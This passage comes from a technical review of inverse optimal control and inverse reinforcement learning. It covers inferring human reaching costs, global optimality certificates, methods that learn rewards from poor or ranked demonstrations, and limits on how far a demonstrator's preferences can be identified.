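*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier analysis of two people, allows a better comparison because it used the same algorithm with both constant and changing weights. It fitted the weights separately for each posture, using ten of one person's movements, then tested them on that person's other ten movements and on 20 by a second person. Errors are again in degrees.

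| Sections of the movement | Weights per posture | Fitted movements | Same person, new movements | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.41 | 10.88 | 11.45 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.43 | 7.71 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.60 | 7.02 | 8.19 |

Allowing the weights to change clearly helped, even for movements that the algorithm hadn't seen. Increasing the number of sections from six to eight improved the fit to the first person but made the predictions for the second slightly worse, which may be an early sign of overfitting. With constant weights, the error was already about 10 degrees, well below the 2026 baseline. One person is a small sample, but this low error suggests that some of the 2026 improvement came from fitting postures separately or fitting joint angles directly.

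In the 2026 analysis, Mehrdad and colleagues fitted a single cost shared by everyone to 75 movements, so overfitting is less of a concern. It predicted people's movements as well as the personal costs did. They conclude that a single principle may govern reaching, with joint acceleration mattering most at the start and end and torque change contributing in the middle. Energy, which made up about 40% of the cost in the original analysis, had little influence. They suggest that when prediction errors are as large as the baseline's, many combinations of costs fit equally badly, so the earlier conclusion about energy may be unreliable. The same caution applies to their own model, whose predictions from the third posture were still wrong by about 18 degrees.

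### Predicting movement in a new setting

If an inferred cost is what people minimise, it should predict what they do when the task changes. *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) tested this with eight people. Each person pushed or pulled a handle to steer a cursor up or down as it crossed a screen, and earned more points for finishing closer to a target. The experimenters knew the value of the points, so they could measure people's dislike of effort against it.

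They fitted seven parameters to each person's behaviour in a simple version of the task. They then used the same costs to predict behaviour when the middle of the screen became a virtual cliff, below which a strong force pulled the cursor down. In two further versions, random disturbances could push the cursor over the edge.

The model correctly predicted that people would steer higher when the cliff was more dangerous. The average peak height above the middle of the screen was 2.6 cm in the simple task, matching the prediction, and 10.0 cm with the cliff and the larger disturbances, compared with a predicted 11.7 cm. In all four versions, the average correlation between predicted and actual cursor positions was at least 0.88.

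Correlation is a lenient test, though, because predictions that are always 25% too high can still have a correlation of 1 with the data. When Berniker and colleagues compared four measures of each person's height and force with the predictions, 19 of the 32 comparisons in the simple task showed a significant difference. The number rose to 25 with the cliff, 29 with small disturbances and 27 with large ones. The cost functions were therefore inaccurate even in the task the researchers had fitted them to, and mostly did worse in the others.

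Berniker and colleagues could neither conclude nor rule out that people kept the same cost. The 150 trials might have been too few for people to learn the best response to the cliff. The form of the cost, a sum of squared quantities, might have been wrong. Or people might change their costs between settings. A prediction could fail because the demonstrator is unskilled or because the cost is wrong, so an experimenter would also need to check whether behaviour moves towards the prediction with longer practice.

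Evidence for combining energy and smoothness is mixed in other reaching tasks. Berret and colleagues report that their mixture also accurately predicted reaches to single points. In a different task, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* found average hand-path errors of 5.5 cm for a composite cost and 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic one, not a significant difference. Energy alone gave the largest error of the costs tested, 15.5 cm, although it was among the best single costs in the bar task.

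### A good prediction from the wrong cost

An analyst can predict a movement well without identifying the person's objective. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who reaches 8 cm towards a target 10 cm away, moves one joint and always takes the same time. Acceleration is then proportional to the length of the reach, and so is torque, because the arm's inertia is fixed. Penalties on squared acceleration and squared torque can therefore both take the form 0.25x², and both predict 8 cm. No fitting method can distinguish between them from these reaches, however little noise there is.

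If a weight strapped to the arm doubles its inertia, each acceleration requires twice the torque, so the torque penalty quadruples to x², while the acceleration penalty stays the same. A person who dislikes acceleration should still reach 8 cm, but a person who dislikes torque should reach only 10/(1 + 1) = 5 cm.

A robot that only has to predict the same person's reaches without the weight can use either cost function. Engineers who want to use the cost function in a robot with a heavier arm need to know which one is right, and they would learn more about that from one experiment with the weight than from thousands more ordinary reaches.

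## Tests of whether a demonstration is globally optimal

The analyses of the pointing data assumed that people's reaches were optimal for some mixture of costs. Two methods, proposed in 2014 and 2022, test this assumption by checking whether any cost in a chosen family would make a recorded movement globally optimal. If none would, the 2014 method measures how much the person could have reduced the cost, and the 2022 method measures how far the movement is from the nearest optimal movement.

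### A lower bound on the remaining cost

Nobody can compare a demonstration with all its alternatives one by one, so *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) uses a lower bound that applies to all of them at once.

Suppose that under control u the state x changes at the rate f(x, u), and that cost builds up at the rate ℓ(x, u), the running cost. The value function is the lowest cost that anyone could still incur between state x at time t and the end of the movement. The analyst doesn't need to know it exactly, only a function v(t, x) that never exceeds it. A smooth v has this property if it is zero at every permitted end state and satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman inequality

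ℓ(x, u) + ∂v/∂t + ∇v · f(x, u) ≥ 0

for every permitted time, state and control. The last two terms are the rate at which v changes along a trajectory, so the inequality means that v never falls faster than the cost builds up. Adding up the left-hand side, which we call the slack, over a whole trajectory τ gives

C(τ) + v(end) − v(start) ≥ 0, and therefore C(τ) ≥ v(start).

Every trajectory from that start has a cost of at least v(start). If the slack is zero all along the demonstration, the demonstration's cost is exactly v(start), and the function v is a certificate that it is globally optimal. If the slack along the demonstration adds up to ε, its cost is v(start) + ε, which is at most ε above the optimal cost.

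One of Pauwels and colleagues' test problems is simple enough to solve by hand. We can picture it as a corridor with doors at x = −1 and x = 1 metre. A person walks at up to 1 metre per second and wants to leave as soon as possible, so the running cost is 1. The value function is the distance to the nearer door, 1 − |x|. It has a kink in the middle, but smooth lower bounds can come as close to it as we like. A person who starts at x = 0.5 and takes the right-hand door needs 0.5 seconds, which matches the lower bound.

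Now suppose (our own addition) that the person always uses the left-hand door out of habit, and walks there at full speed. Small changes of speed would only delay them, so this is a local optimum. But the walk takes 1.5 seconds, and no valid v is higher than 0.5 at the start, so the slack adds up to at least 1. With the cost fixed as time, the certificate does detect a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum, and the smallest possible ε is 1, the number of seconds the person wasted.

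### Searching for the cost and the certificate together

In the inverse problem, ℓ is unknown too. Pauwels and colleagues let both ℓ and v be polynomials with unknown coefficients. If the dynamics are also polynomial, the slack is a polynomial whose coefficients depend linearly on those of ℓ and v.

The difficulty is that the slack must not be negative at any of infinitely many combinations of state and control. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere. In another of their test problems, a point moves with velocity u inside a disc of radius 1 and has to reach the edge, with running cost |x|² + |u|². Taking v = 1 − |x|² makes the slack

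|x|² + |u|² − 2x · u = |x − u|²,

which is never negative and is zero when u = x. This proves that moving outwards at a speed equal to the distance from the centre is globally optimal. In general, the slack only has to be non-negative within the permitted region, so the method also allows sums of squares multiplied by the polynomials that define the region.

A computer can search for such sums by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization. The search adjusts ℓ and v together to minimize ε, now the average slack over the recorded points. Because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Unlike two-level fitting, it also doesn't solve the forward problem.

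Pauwels and colleagues tried this on the corridor with 100 recorded positions and polynomials of degree 16. The slack was tiny, but the inferred cost did not resemble the true one. They then added a penalty on the size of the cost's coefficients, which favours costs with few terms, and recovered the constant running cost. The slack was larger because a polynomial can't reproduce the kink in the middle of the corridor. They also needed the penalty to recover the true cost in their two-dimensional tests, where the result was still reasonably accurate after they added random errors of up to 0.1 to the controls.

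### Costs that fit for the wrong reasons

The certificate shows why the penalty was needed. For any smooth function g of the state, adding its rate of change along the trajectory, ∇g · f(x, u), to the running cost changes the total cost by g(end) − g(start). If g has the same value at every permitted end state, this change is the same for all trajectories from a given start, so optimal trajectories stay optimal.

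In the corridor, let g = 1 − x², which is zero at both doors. Its rate of change is −2xu, so the same door is always optimal under the running costs 1 and 1 − 2xu. An analyst who inferred the second would think the person enjoyed moving away from the middle, and no recording from this corridor could show otherwise. With a third door in the middle, the two costs can lead to different choices. From x = 0.4, the total under the first cost is 0.4 for the middle door and 0.6 for the right-hand door, so the middle door is optimal. Under the second, the totals are 0.56 and −0.24, so the right-hand door is optimal.

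The condition on g matters when a movement can end in several places, because g may then favour one ending over another. *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014), which develops the theory more fully, describes the ambiguity as holding for any smooth g, which is too general in that case. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) includes the condition.

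An added term can also be the whole cost. If the person's destination is the middle of the corridor, a running cost of −2xu gives every path from x₀ the same total, x₀², so they are all optimal. To exclude such costs, along with the zero cost, Pauwels and colleagues require the slack to add up to 1 over a region of states and controls. A cost that makes every path optimal fails this requirement because its slack is zero everywhere. Pauwels and colleagues prove that the rule works if the system can get from any state in the region to any other within a limited time, and they give a counterexample in which the system can only move forwards. The rule doesn't exclude 1 − 2xu, though. The penalty is lower for 1 because it has fewer terms. Choosing 1 for that reason is a judgement about what costs are likely to look like, which the data can't confirm.

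Regularities in the data cause a different problem, because a meaningless cost can fit them perfectly. Everyone in the corridor walks at full speed, so the cost (1 − u²)² is zero on every recording and never negative elsewhere. With v = 0, this certifies every recording as exactly optimal for a cost that has nothing to do with leaving. Rouot and Lasserre ran into this problem with a simple model related to wheeled robots, where the true cost was time. When they allowed only squared controls, they recovered a cost equivalent to time, with ε = 0.083 for a v of degree 10 and 0.044 for degree 14. When they also allowed fourth powers, the search returned the two-control version of (1 − u²)², which fitted better than the true cost, with ε = 0.

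### Distance to the nearest optimal movement

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, measure the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that is globally optimal for some choice of non-negative weights on the cost features. If the distance is large, no such weights can explain the recording, and the analyst should change the features.

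In the reaching example from the KKT-residual discussion, the cost is (x − 10)² + wx² with w ≥ 0. The best reach is 10/(1 + w), so the set of optimal reaches contains reaches of up to 10 cm. A reach of 8 cm is in this set, while a reach of 12 cm is at least 2 cm from every reach in it. This distance is easier to judge than a KKT residual because it is in centimetres, whereas Bečanović and colleagues note that a good value for the residual can vary wildly between problems.

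Finding the exact distance is hard, even when every feature is convex, because the set itself can be curved. Bečanović and colleagues therefore bracket it:

- Any member of the set gives an upper bound, since the nearest member can't be further away than that one. They find a good member by local search over the weights, as in two-level fitting.
- For the lower bound, they replace each product of two unknowns, such as a weight times a position, with a new unknown. They then require the matrix of these new unknowns to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of genuine products would be. This turns the problem into a convex one that allows every genuine solution and some impossible ones, so its minimum can't exceed the true distance.

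A numerical example used five quadratic features in two dimensions, with 100 noisy points scattered around a point outside the set. The average distance was 4.09. Local search also gave 4.09, the lower bound was 3.78, and a KKT-residual fit gave 6.98. An analyst who needed an average error below 3 could reject these features from the lower bound alone, even if the local search had missed a better set of weights. The KKT-residual fit would have overstated the features' error by about 70%.

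The test measures each recording separately, so an erratic person could pass on every reach even if no single cost function explains them all. In the example above, reaches of 2 cm and 8 cm both have a distance of zero, but the first requires w = 4 and the second w = 0.25.

### How large a problem the tests can handle

The certificate method needs polynomial dynamics and few variables. Pauwels and colleagues could handle about five variables with polynomials of degree 10, and Rouot and Lasserre could handle six or seven with a polynomial v of degree 12. A two-joint arm has four state variables, two torques and time, and its dynamics contain sines and cosines, which require extra variables to write as polynomials. At degree 10, the main matrix in the search has 252 rows for five variables, but it would have 65,780 for a seven-joint arm, which has 21 variables even without time.

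Later work relaxes some of these limits. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, point out that polynomial dynamics exclude any system with Gaussian noise. They impose the inequality only at randomly sampled states and controls, and bound the probability that it fails elsewhere. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* keeps the sums of squares but allows random disturbances. It proves that, with enough data and high enough degrees, the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal for the inferred cost. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator was optimal for some cost in the family, which is what a test would need to check.

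Bečanović and colleagues' bounds apply to convex quadratic features with linear constraints, and their published examples have only two or three dimensions. Under convexity, every local optimum is global, so a demonstrator cannot be stuck in a worse one. A recording far from the set of global optima must have another explanation, such as clumsiness or a missing feature. For nonconvex features, Bečanović and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the local optima instead.

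Comparing a demonstration's distances to the local and global optima could help identify trapped demonstrators. With the two-valley cost (u² − 1)² + wu, where w ≥ 0, the person stuck at u ≈ 0.93 is at a local optimum for w = 0.5, so the distance to the local optima is zero. The distance to the global optima is only 0.07, because u = 1 is globally optimal when w = 0. If the analyst knew from other evidence that w was at least 0.1, no point in the right-hand valley would be globally optimal, and the distance to the global optima would rise to about 1.94.

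### What a pass or a failure means

If time is the only feature, the certificate test fails with ε = 1 for the person who walks to the far door. The person might be following a habit, or might have a friend waiting outside the left-hand door. The recording is the same in both cases, so the failure shows that the person's behavior doesn't fit this family of costs, but not whether the person chose suboptimally or the family lacks a relevant feature.

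ε can also be large because the degree of the certificate v is too low. In one simulation, Rouot and Lasserre used data known to be optimal for a quadratic cost. When they left the control term out of the family of candidate costs, ε was 0.31, which correctly indicated that the family was too small. But with the right family and a v of degree 4, ε was still 0.07 and the inferred cost was wrong. Raising the degree to 10 reduced ε to 0.0000045 and recovered the true cost. An analyst should therefore raise the degree until ε stops falling before concluding that the family is too small or that the person's demonstration is not optimal.

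Adding features makes the test easier to pass, whether or not they are part of the demonstrator's true cost. Suppose the family also includes the velocity u. With a running cost of 1 + 0.6u, the left-hand door costs 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the right-hand door costs 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The trapped person is now globally optimal, and the analyst concludes that they dislike walking to the right. If the family's complexity is unlimited, every demonstration passes. For any finite set of recordings, Pauwels and colleagues construct a polynomial cost that is zero at every recorded point and never negative, so all the recordings count as optimal under it.

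More varied recordings narrow the choice of cost, as *Positivity certificates in optimal control* (2016) also notes. Under the running cost 1 + 0.6u, a person who starts beyond x = 0.6 should use the right-hand door, so starting them at 0.8 would test that cost. If they still go left, a weight between 0.8 and 1 would explain it. If they go left from everywhere in the corridor, a weight of 1 gives a perfect certificate, so a fixed habit of going left would look the same as a preference.

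## Learning from demonstrations known to be poor

Someone guiding a robot arm through a table tennis stroke for the first time knows that the stroke was poor. A method that looks for a cost function under which the stroke was nearly optimal will find the wrong one, and a robot that minimises it will play about as badly as its teacher. Since 2019, researchers have tried to infer cost functions that let the learner outperform the demonstrator. Their methods need some other information about quality, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a limit on how poor each demonstrator was.

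### What a ranking adds

In the reaching example used earlier, the cost of reaching x centimetres towards a target 10 cm away is (x − 10)² + wx², and the best reach is 10/(1 + w). Suppose a beginner reaches only 5 cm. An analyst who assumes that this was optimal will infer w = 1, a strong dislike of effort. Suppose the beginner also makes reaches of 6 and 7 cm and tells the analyst that the longer ones were better. Because 7 cm is better than 6 cm, 9 + 49w < 16 + 36w, so w is below 0.54 and the best reach is longer than 6.5 cm. The ranking rules out w = 1 and shows that the beginner should reach further than 5 cm, but any weight from 0 to 0.54 fits it, so the best reach could be anywhere between 6.5 and 10 cm.

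People make mistakes when they rank, so the usual model is probabilistic:

P(τ₂ beats τ₁) = exp(−C(τ₂)) / (exp(−C(τ₁)) + exp(−C(τ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁))).

The probability that one trajectory is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their costs. Two trajectories with equal costs are each preferred half the time, and a trajectory whose cost is 3 lower than the other's is preferred 95% of the time. This is the maximum entropy model with two alternatives, so the partition function has two terms and is easy to compute. The model makes no assumption about how good the demonstrations are, but whoever ranks them must be able to tell better from worse. It also penalises a constant cost function, which gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison.

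*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this model in an algorithm called T-REX. A neural network assigns a cost to each state and is trained to give higher-ranked demonstrations lower total costs. The algorithm compares random 50-step pieces of the demonstrations, so it can get thousands of training pairs from a handful of demonstrations. A reinforcement learning algorithm then finds low-cost behaviour by trial and error.

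### T-REX on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run as far as possible: HalfCheetah (two legs), Hopper (one leg) and Ant (four legs). The demonstrations came from an agent at successive points in its training on the true reward. T-REX received only the worst demonstrations, ranked by their true scores. The learner also received a standard penalty on joint torque. The table gives the distances travelled, including those of an agent fully trained on the true reward.

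| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
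| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight tests, and in two of the Hopper tests it almost matched the agent trained on the true reward. Ant was much harder. With 40 demonstrations, the T-REX agent travelled only about an eighth as far as the best one, and its learned reward was less closely correlated with the true one.

The first HalfCheetah result shows a limit on this kind of improvement. In its worst demonstrations, the robot crawled. T-REX went almost four times as far as the best of these, but Brown and colleagues report that it did so by crawling faster. The demonstrating agent later progressed from crawling to trying to walk upright as it trained on the true reward, so the optimizer could probably have got past crawling. The learned cost seems to have favoured crawling, perhaps because every ranked demonstration was a crawl.

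On Hopper, T-REX tolerated ranking errors in up to about 15% of pairs. In most tests, it also did about as well when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by the order in which the agent had produced them, which requires only that the agent was improving. That assumption is safer for a training algorithm than for people, who may, with practice, settle on the worse of two solutions.

### Rankings made from noise

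Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations, or they are all equally poor. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proposed D-REX for these cases. D-REX creates a ranking by making the behaviour worse on purpose. It first trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to imitate the demonstrator. It then runs the policy many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and assumes that runs with a smaller share of random actions are better. T-REX then learns a cost from this ranking.

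The learner can outperform the demonstrator this way if random errors change a feature mostly in one direction. For example, random actions make a running robot slower and rarely make it faster. The learner therefore infers from the ranking that higher speed lowers the cost, and it can run faster than the demonstrator did.

Brown and colleagues also showed that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the combined effect of errors in the learned reward and in the learner's attempt to optimize it. A worse demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, so beating the demonstrator isn't a demanding standard on its own.

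They calculated that each random comparison should rule out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven comparisons could rule out 99% of them. Comparisons between similar movements are less informative. In the reaching example, learning that 6 cm beats 5 cm gives w < 0.82, which the comparison between 7 and 6 cm already implied.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, pointed out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If three runs have 0%, 1% and 100% noise, its fit pushes the cost of the middle run halfway between the other two, just as it would for 0%, 50% and 100%. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in ten tasks and found that performance at noise level η closely followed an S-shaped curve,

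y₀ + c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))).

The constants differ between tasks and policies, so their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates them. It has three steps:

1. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method fits a rough reward and a policy to the poor demonstrations.
2. The algorithm runs this policy at many noise levels, scores each run with the rough reward and fits the curve to the scores.
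3. A new network learns a reward whose total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level.

The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Chen and colleagues also added noise while fitting that reward to make it more reliable on noisy runs.

The next table compares the scores of the learned policies under the true reward. The rows come from separate experiments with different demonstrations.

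| Experiment | Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Brown and colleagues | Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Chen and colleagues | Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration every time, but the experimenters selected favourable results. Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs. Chen and colleagues fitted five rewards with each method and trained policies only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't make that choice. On Hopper, D-REX also lost to GAIL, a standard imitation method. GAIL scored 2,700 from the same demonstrations, so an imitator can sometimes beat its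 demonstrator without any ranking.

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a real robot arm that had to return a table tennis ball with topspin. They gave five poor demonstrations by guiding the arm through weak strokes. The learned stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for the method that supplied the rough reward. In ten successful strokes, the ball travelled 32% faster on average than in the demonstrations, and its downward acceleration, which topspin increases, was 14% higher.

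### When noise gives the wrong ranking

The argument for D-REX is that adding noise to an imitation policy increases its mistakes. If the policy picks the best of many actions with probability β, and a share ε of its actions are random, it makes about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) mistakes in T steps, a number that rises with ε. But this assumes the steps are independent, whereas one early mistake, such as going round the wrong side of a cup, can determine the cost of everything that follows.

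Noise can even improve a poor policy. In many of the video games that Brown and colleagues also tested, an imitation policy without noise got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never release a new ball, and an occasional random action would restart the game. Brown and colleagues therefore added a little noise even to the best-ranked runs.

The two-valley cost (u² − 1)² + 0.5u shows when to expect this. If a demonstrator is on top of the ridge, at u ≈ 0.13, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 lower the average cost from 1.03 to 0.74, because there is lower ground on both sides. Ranking noisier demonstrations as worse would then get the order backwards. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) raises two other problems with noise: its effect depends on whether it happens to hit a critical moment, and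 it produces only some kinds of poor behaviour.

A different problem arises when the demonstrator is at the bottom of the costlier right-hand valley, at u ≈ 0.93. Errors with a standard deviation of s raise the average cost by about 3.2s² + 3s⁴, so more noise is worse on average, and the ranking correctly puts the bottom of this valley above the points around it. But errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 cross the ridge only about three times in 100,000, so the ranking contains nothing from the left-hand valley, where the lowest cost is 1.0 lower.

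With larger errors, of standard deviation 1, about 21% of the noisy movements cross the ridge into the better valley, and about 8% of all the noisy movements have a lower cost than the demonstration. D-REX would still rank all of these below the demonstration, because it ranks by noise level, not outcome. SSRR would do much the same, since it gives all runs at one noise level the same target score. Larger noise therefore helps only if someone judges the results. In a movement with many steps, independent errors tend to cancel out, so an error that lasts several steps is more likely to carry a hand round the other side of a cup.

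Features shared between the valleys could help without any new movements. With small noise, ranking the demonstration above everything around it amounts to assuming that it is locally optimal. An analyst who knows that the cost has the form (u² − 1)² + wu can then recover w = 0.5, as before, and locate the left-hand valley. A neural network trained only on the right-hand valley has no such formula to extend. The assumption of local optimality fails if the demonstrator is in the worse valley and also misses its lowest point. From a demonstrator at u = 0.7, partway up the side of the valley, the analyst would infer w ≈ 1.4 instead of 0.5.

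Human rankings of movements from both valleys address the problem most directly. Under the pairwise model, a judge comparing the bottoms of the two valleys would choose the left one 73% of the time. If 100 independent judgements split 73 to 27, the estimated difference in cost is ln(73/27) ≈ 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.23. But someone must first produce a movement in the left valley, perhaps with a planner. The judge must also perceive the cost, and a person watching two reaches can't feel which one takes more effort. Even with video games, the online workers whom Brown and colleagues hired for their T-REX tests ranked only 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, although T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

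### Demonstrators of differing skill

Large collections of demonstrations often come from many people, and differences between them can reveal which actions are good. Suppose Ann and Bob contribute equal amounts of data, and Ann takes 80% of her actions from a good policy and 20% from a poor one, while Bob does the reverse. If only the good policy takes a certain action, Ann will account for 80% of its occurrences. An algorithm can therefore sort actions by how well they predict who took them. But the data would look the same if Ann were the worse demonstrator, so someone who knows the task has to say which group of actions is good.

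Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, developed this idea into a method called LEOS-IL. It estimates each demonstrator's skill and the probability that each action is optimal, with an expert checking a few actions. Five checks were enough in the main experiments, and one worked about as well. A learner then practises in simulation, with rewards guided by these probabilities, which the algorithm keeps refining.

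Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six artificial demonstrators that mixed actions from a well-trained policy with actions from an early, poor one. In one test, good actions made up 10% to 90% of each demonstrator's data and half of the data overall. In a harder test, they made up 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data and a tenth overall. The table compares LEOS-IL with the best of five other methods given the same data. Pan and colleagues don't list the good policy's scores with these results, so the second column estimates them from the half-good data, where the good policy's score should be roughly the average plus one standard deviation.

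| Robot | Good policy (estimate) | LEOS-IL, half good | Best other, half good | LEOS-IL, a tenth good | Best other, a tenth good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,800 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,900 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 5,600 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

LEOS-IL at least doubled the best rival score in almost every case, and it performed well even when nine actions in ten were poor. But it didn't beat the good policy on any robot. It found good behaviour already in the data, whereas T-REX, D-REX and SSRR aim to exceed the best behaviour in their data. Pan and colleagues also gave the algorithm the true overall share of good actions, which a user would have to guess. The method also depends on demonstrators differing in skill. In the harder test, where they were nearly alike, only 43% to 79%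 of the actions it first labelled good were good, though practice and relabelling raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%.

Pan and colleagues didn't test T-REX, D-REX or SSRR, so these scores can't show how far methods for beating a demonstrator have advanced since 2020. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) still called SSRR the state of the art for continuous control. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) used four demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks, but compared its method with only two other imitation methods on those tasks. SSRR scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, far above its demonstrator's 1,085, but a well-trained policy now scores about 15,900 on a slightly different version of the task.

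A demonstrator may also be skilled but physically limited. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who can't perform every action that the robot can. It contrasts them with the demonstrators that T-REX, D-REX and SSRR assume, and says those methods uncover near-optimal behaviour hidden in the data. That description fits LEOS-IL better than T-REX, because T-REX's first set of HalfCheetah demonstrations covered at most 6% of the achievable distance.

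### Limits on how poor a demonstrator was

A racing team may employ professionals, test drivers and juniors, and may know roughly how much worse each is than the best. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied what such knowledge adds. They assume that one expert is optimal and that each of the others loses at most a known amount ξ relative to that expert from any starting state. They ask which costs are consistent with the behaviour of all the experts.

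Suppose that in the cup example an optimal expert reaches round the near side, while another person always reaches round the far side, at a cost known to be at most 1.5 above the optimum. The far side's cost must then be between 0 and 1.5 higher than the near side's. The known limit lets us compare the two valleys, which a local fit does not.

A suboptimal expert is most informative when they act differently from the optimal one but lose little by doing so. If a driver brakes late at all ten corners of a circuit and loses at most one second in total, late braking loses at most a tenth of a second per corner on average. An expert who copies the optimal one adds no information, and neither does one whose limit on loss is so loose that any cost function would satisfy it. Poiani and colleagues proved that using the extra experts can require much more data, especially if they rarely choose some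 of their actions. These results cover finite sets of states and actions, so they don't yet apply directly to continuous movement.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for an optimal expert. Their method takes a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum and keeps only the costs that satisfy every limit. If the near-side person loses at most 1 and the far-side person at most 1.5, the extra cost of the far side lies between −1 and 1.5. It could still be positive or negative, but each new demonstrator can only narrow the range. They proved that enough demonstrators with varied abilities can reveal the costs that make the best policy optimal, even if none of them is close to that policy.

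Kim and colleagues illustrated this with a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so each performed poorly in a different way. They measured how suboptimal the truly best policy looked under the inferred reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy fit to the pooled data. Ranking the demonstrators would have helped little here, because none was clearly better than another.

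Limits alone don't rule out a constant cost, under which every policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the cost that satisfies the limits and, among those that do, best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. Rankings complement limits because they give the sign of a cost difference, while limits cap its size.

More data can't make up for ignoring the experts' shortcomings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers K experts whom the analyst treats as optimal, although each may be suboptimal by up to ε. The guaranteed accuracy of the recovered reward then worsens by 2Kε, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

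Declared limits are hard to set because they refer to the unknown cost. If the far side really costs 1 more and the analyst declares a limit of 0.5 for the person who uses it, the true cost is excluded. A limit of 10 is safe but rules out almost nothing. The limit also needs a fixed cost scale, since multiplying the cost by ten turns a loss of 1.5 into 15. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually, while monitoring violations and the performance of the learned behaviour. Performance is the more useful check. A constant cost satisfies even the tightest limits, so the absence of violations doesn't show that the limits are true.

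## How far a wrong model of the demonstrator can mislead

Local optimality, global optimality and a limit on how much a demonstrator loses are all assumptions about how well the demonstrator plans. Several researchers have studied how much such assumptions determine the inferred cost function, and how wrong that function can be when the assumptions are false. Most of their results are for finite sets of states and actions, so applying them to continuous movement takes some care.

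### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a demonstrator by a pair (p, C), where C is a cost function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a cost function into behaviour. One possible planner chooses the globally optimal behaviour, and another improves the last movement by small changes. The analyst sees only the behaviour, p(C).

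They prove that for any behaviour and any cost function, some planner produces that behaviour from that cost function. The proof is a single step: take the planner that ignores the cost function and always outputs the observed behaviour. For example, all of these pairs explain someone who always reaches round the far side of the cup:

- a planner that finds the global optimum, with a cost that is lower for long reaches;
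- a planner that repeats the last route and smooths it, with an ordinary dislike of effort;
- a planner that always reaches round the far side, with a cost of zero for everything;
- a planner that picks the costliest reach available, with the first cost's sign reversed.

More recordings wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

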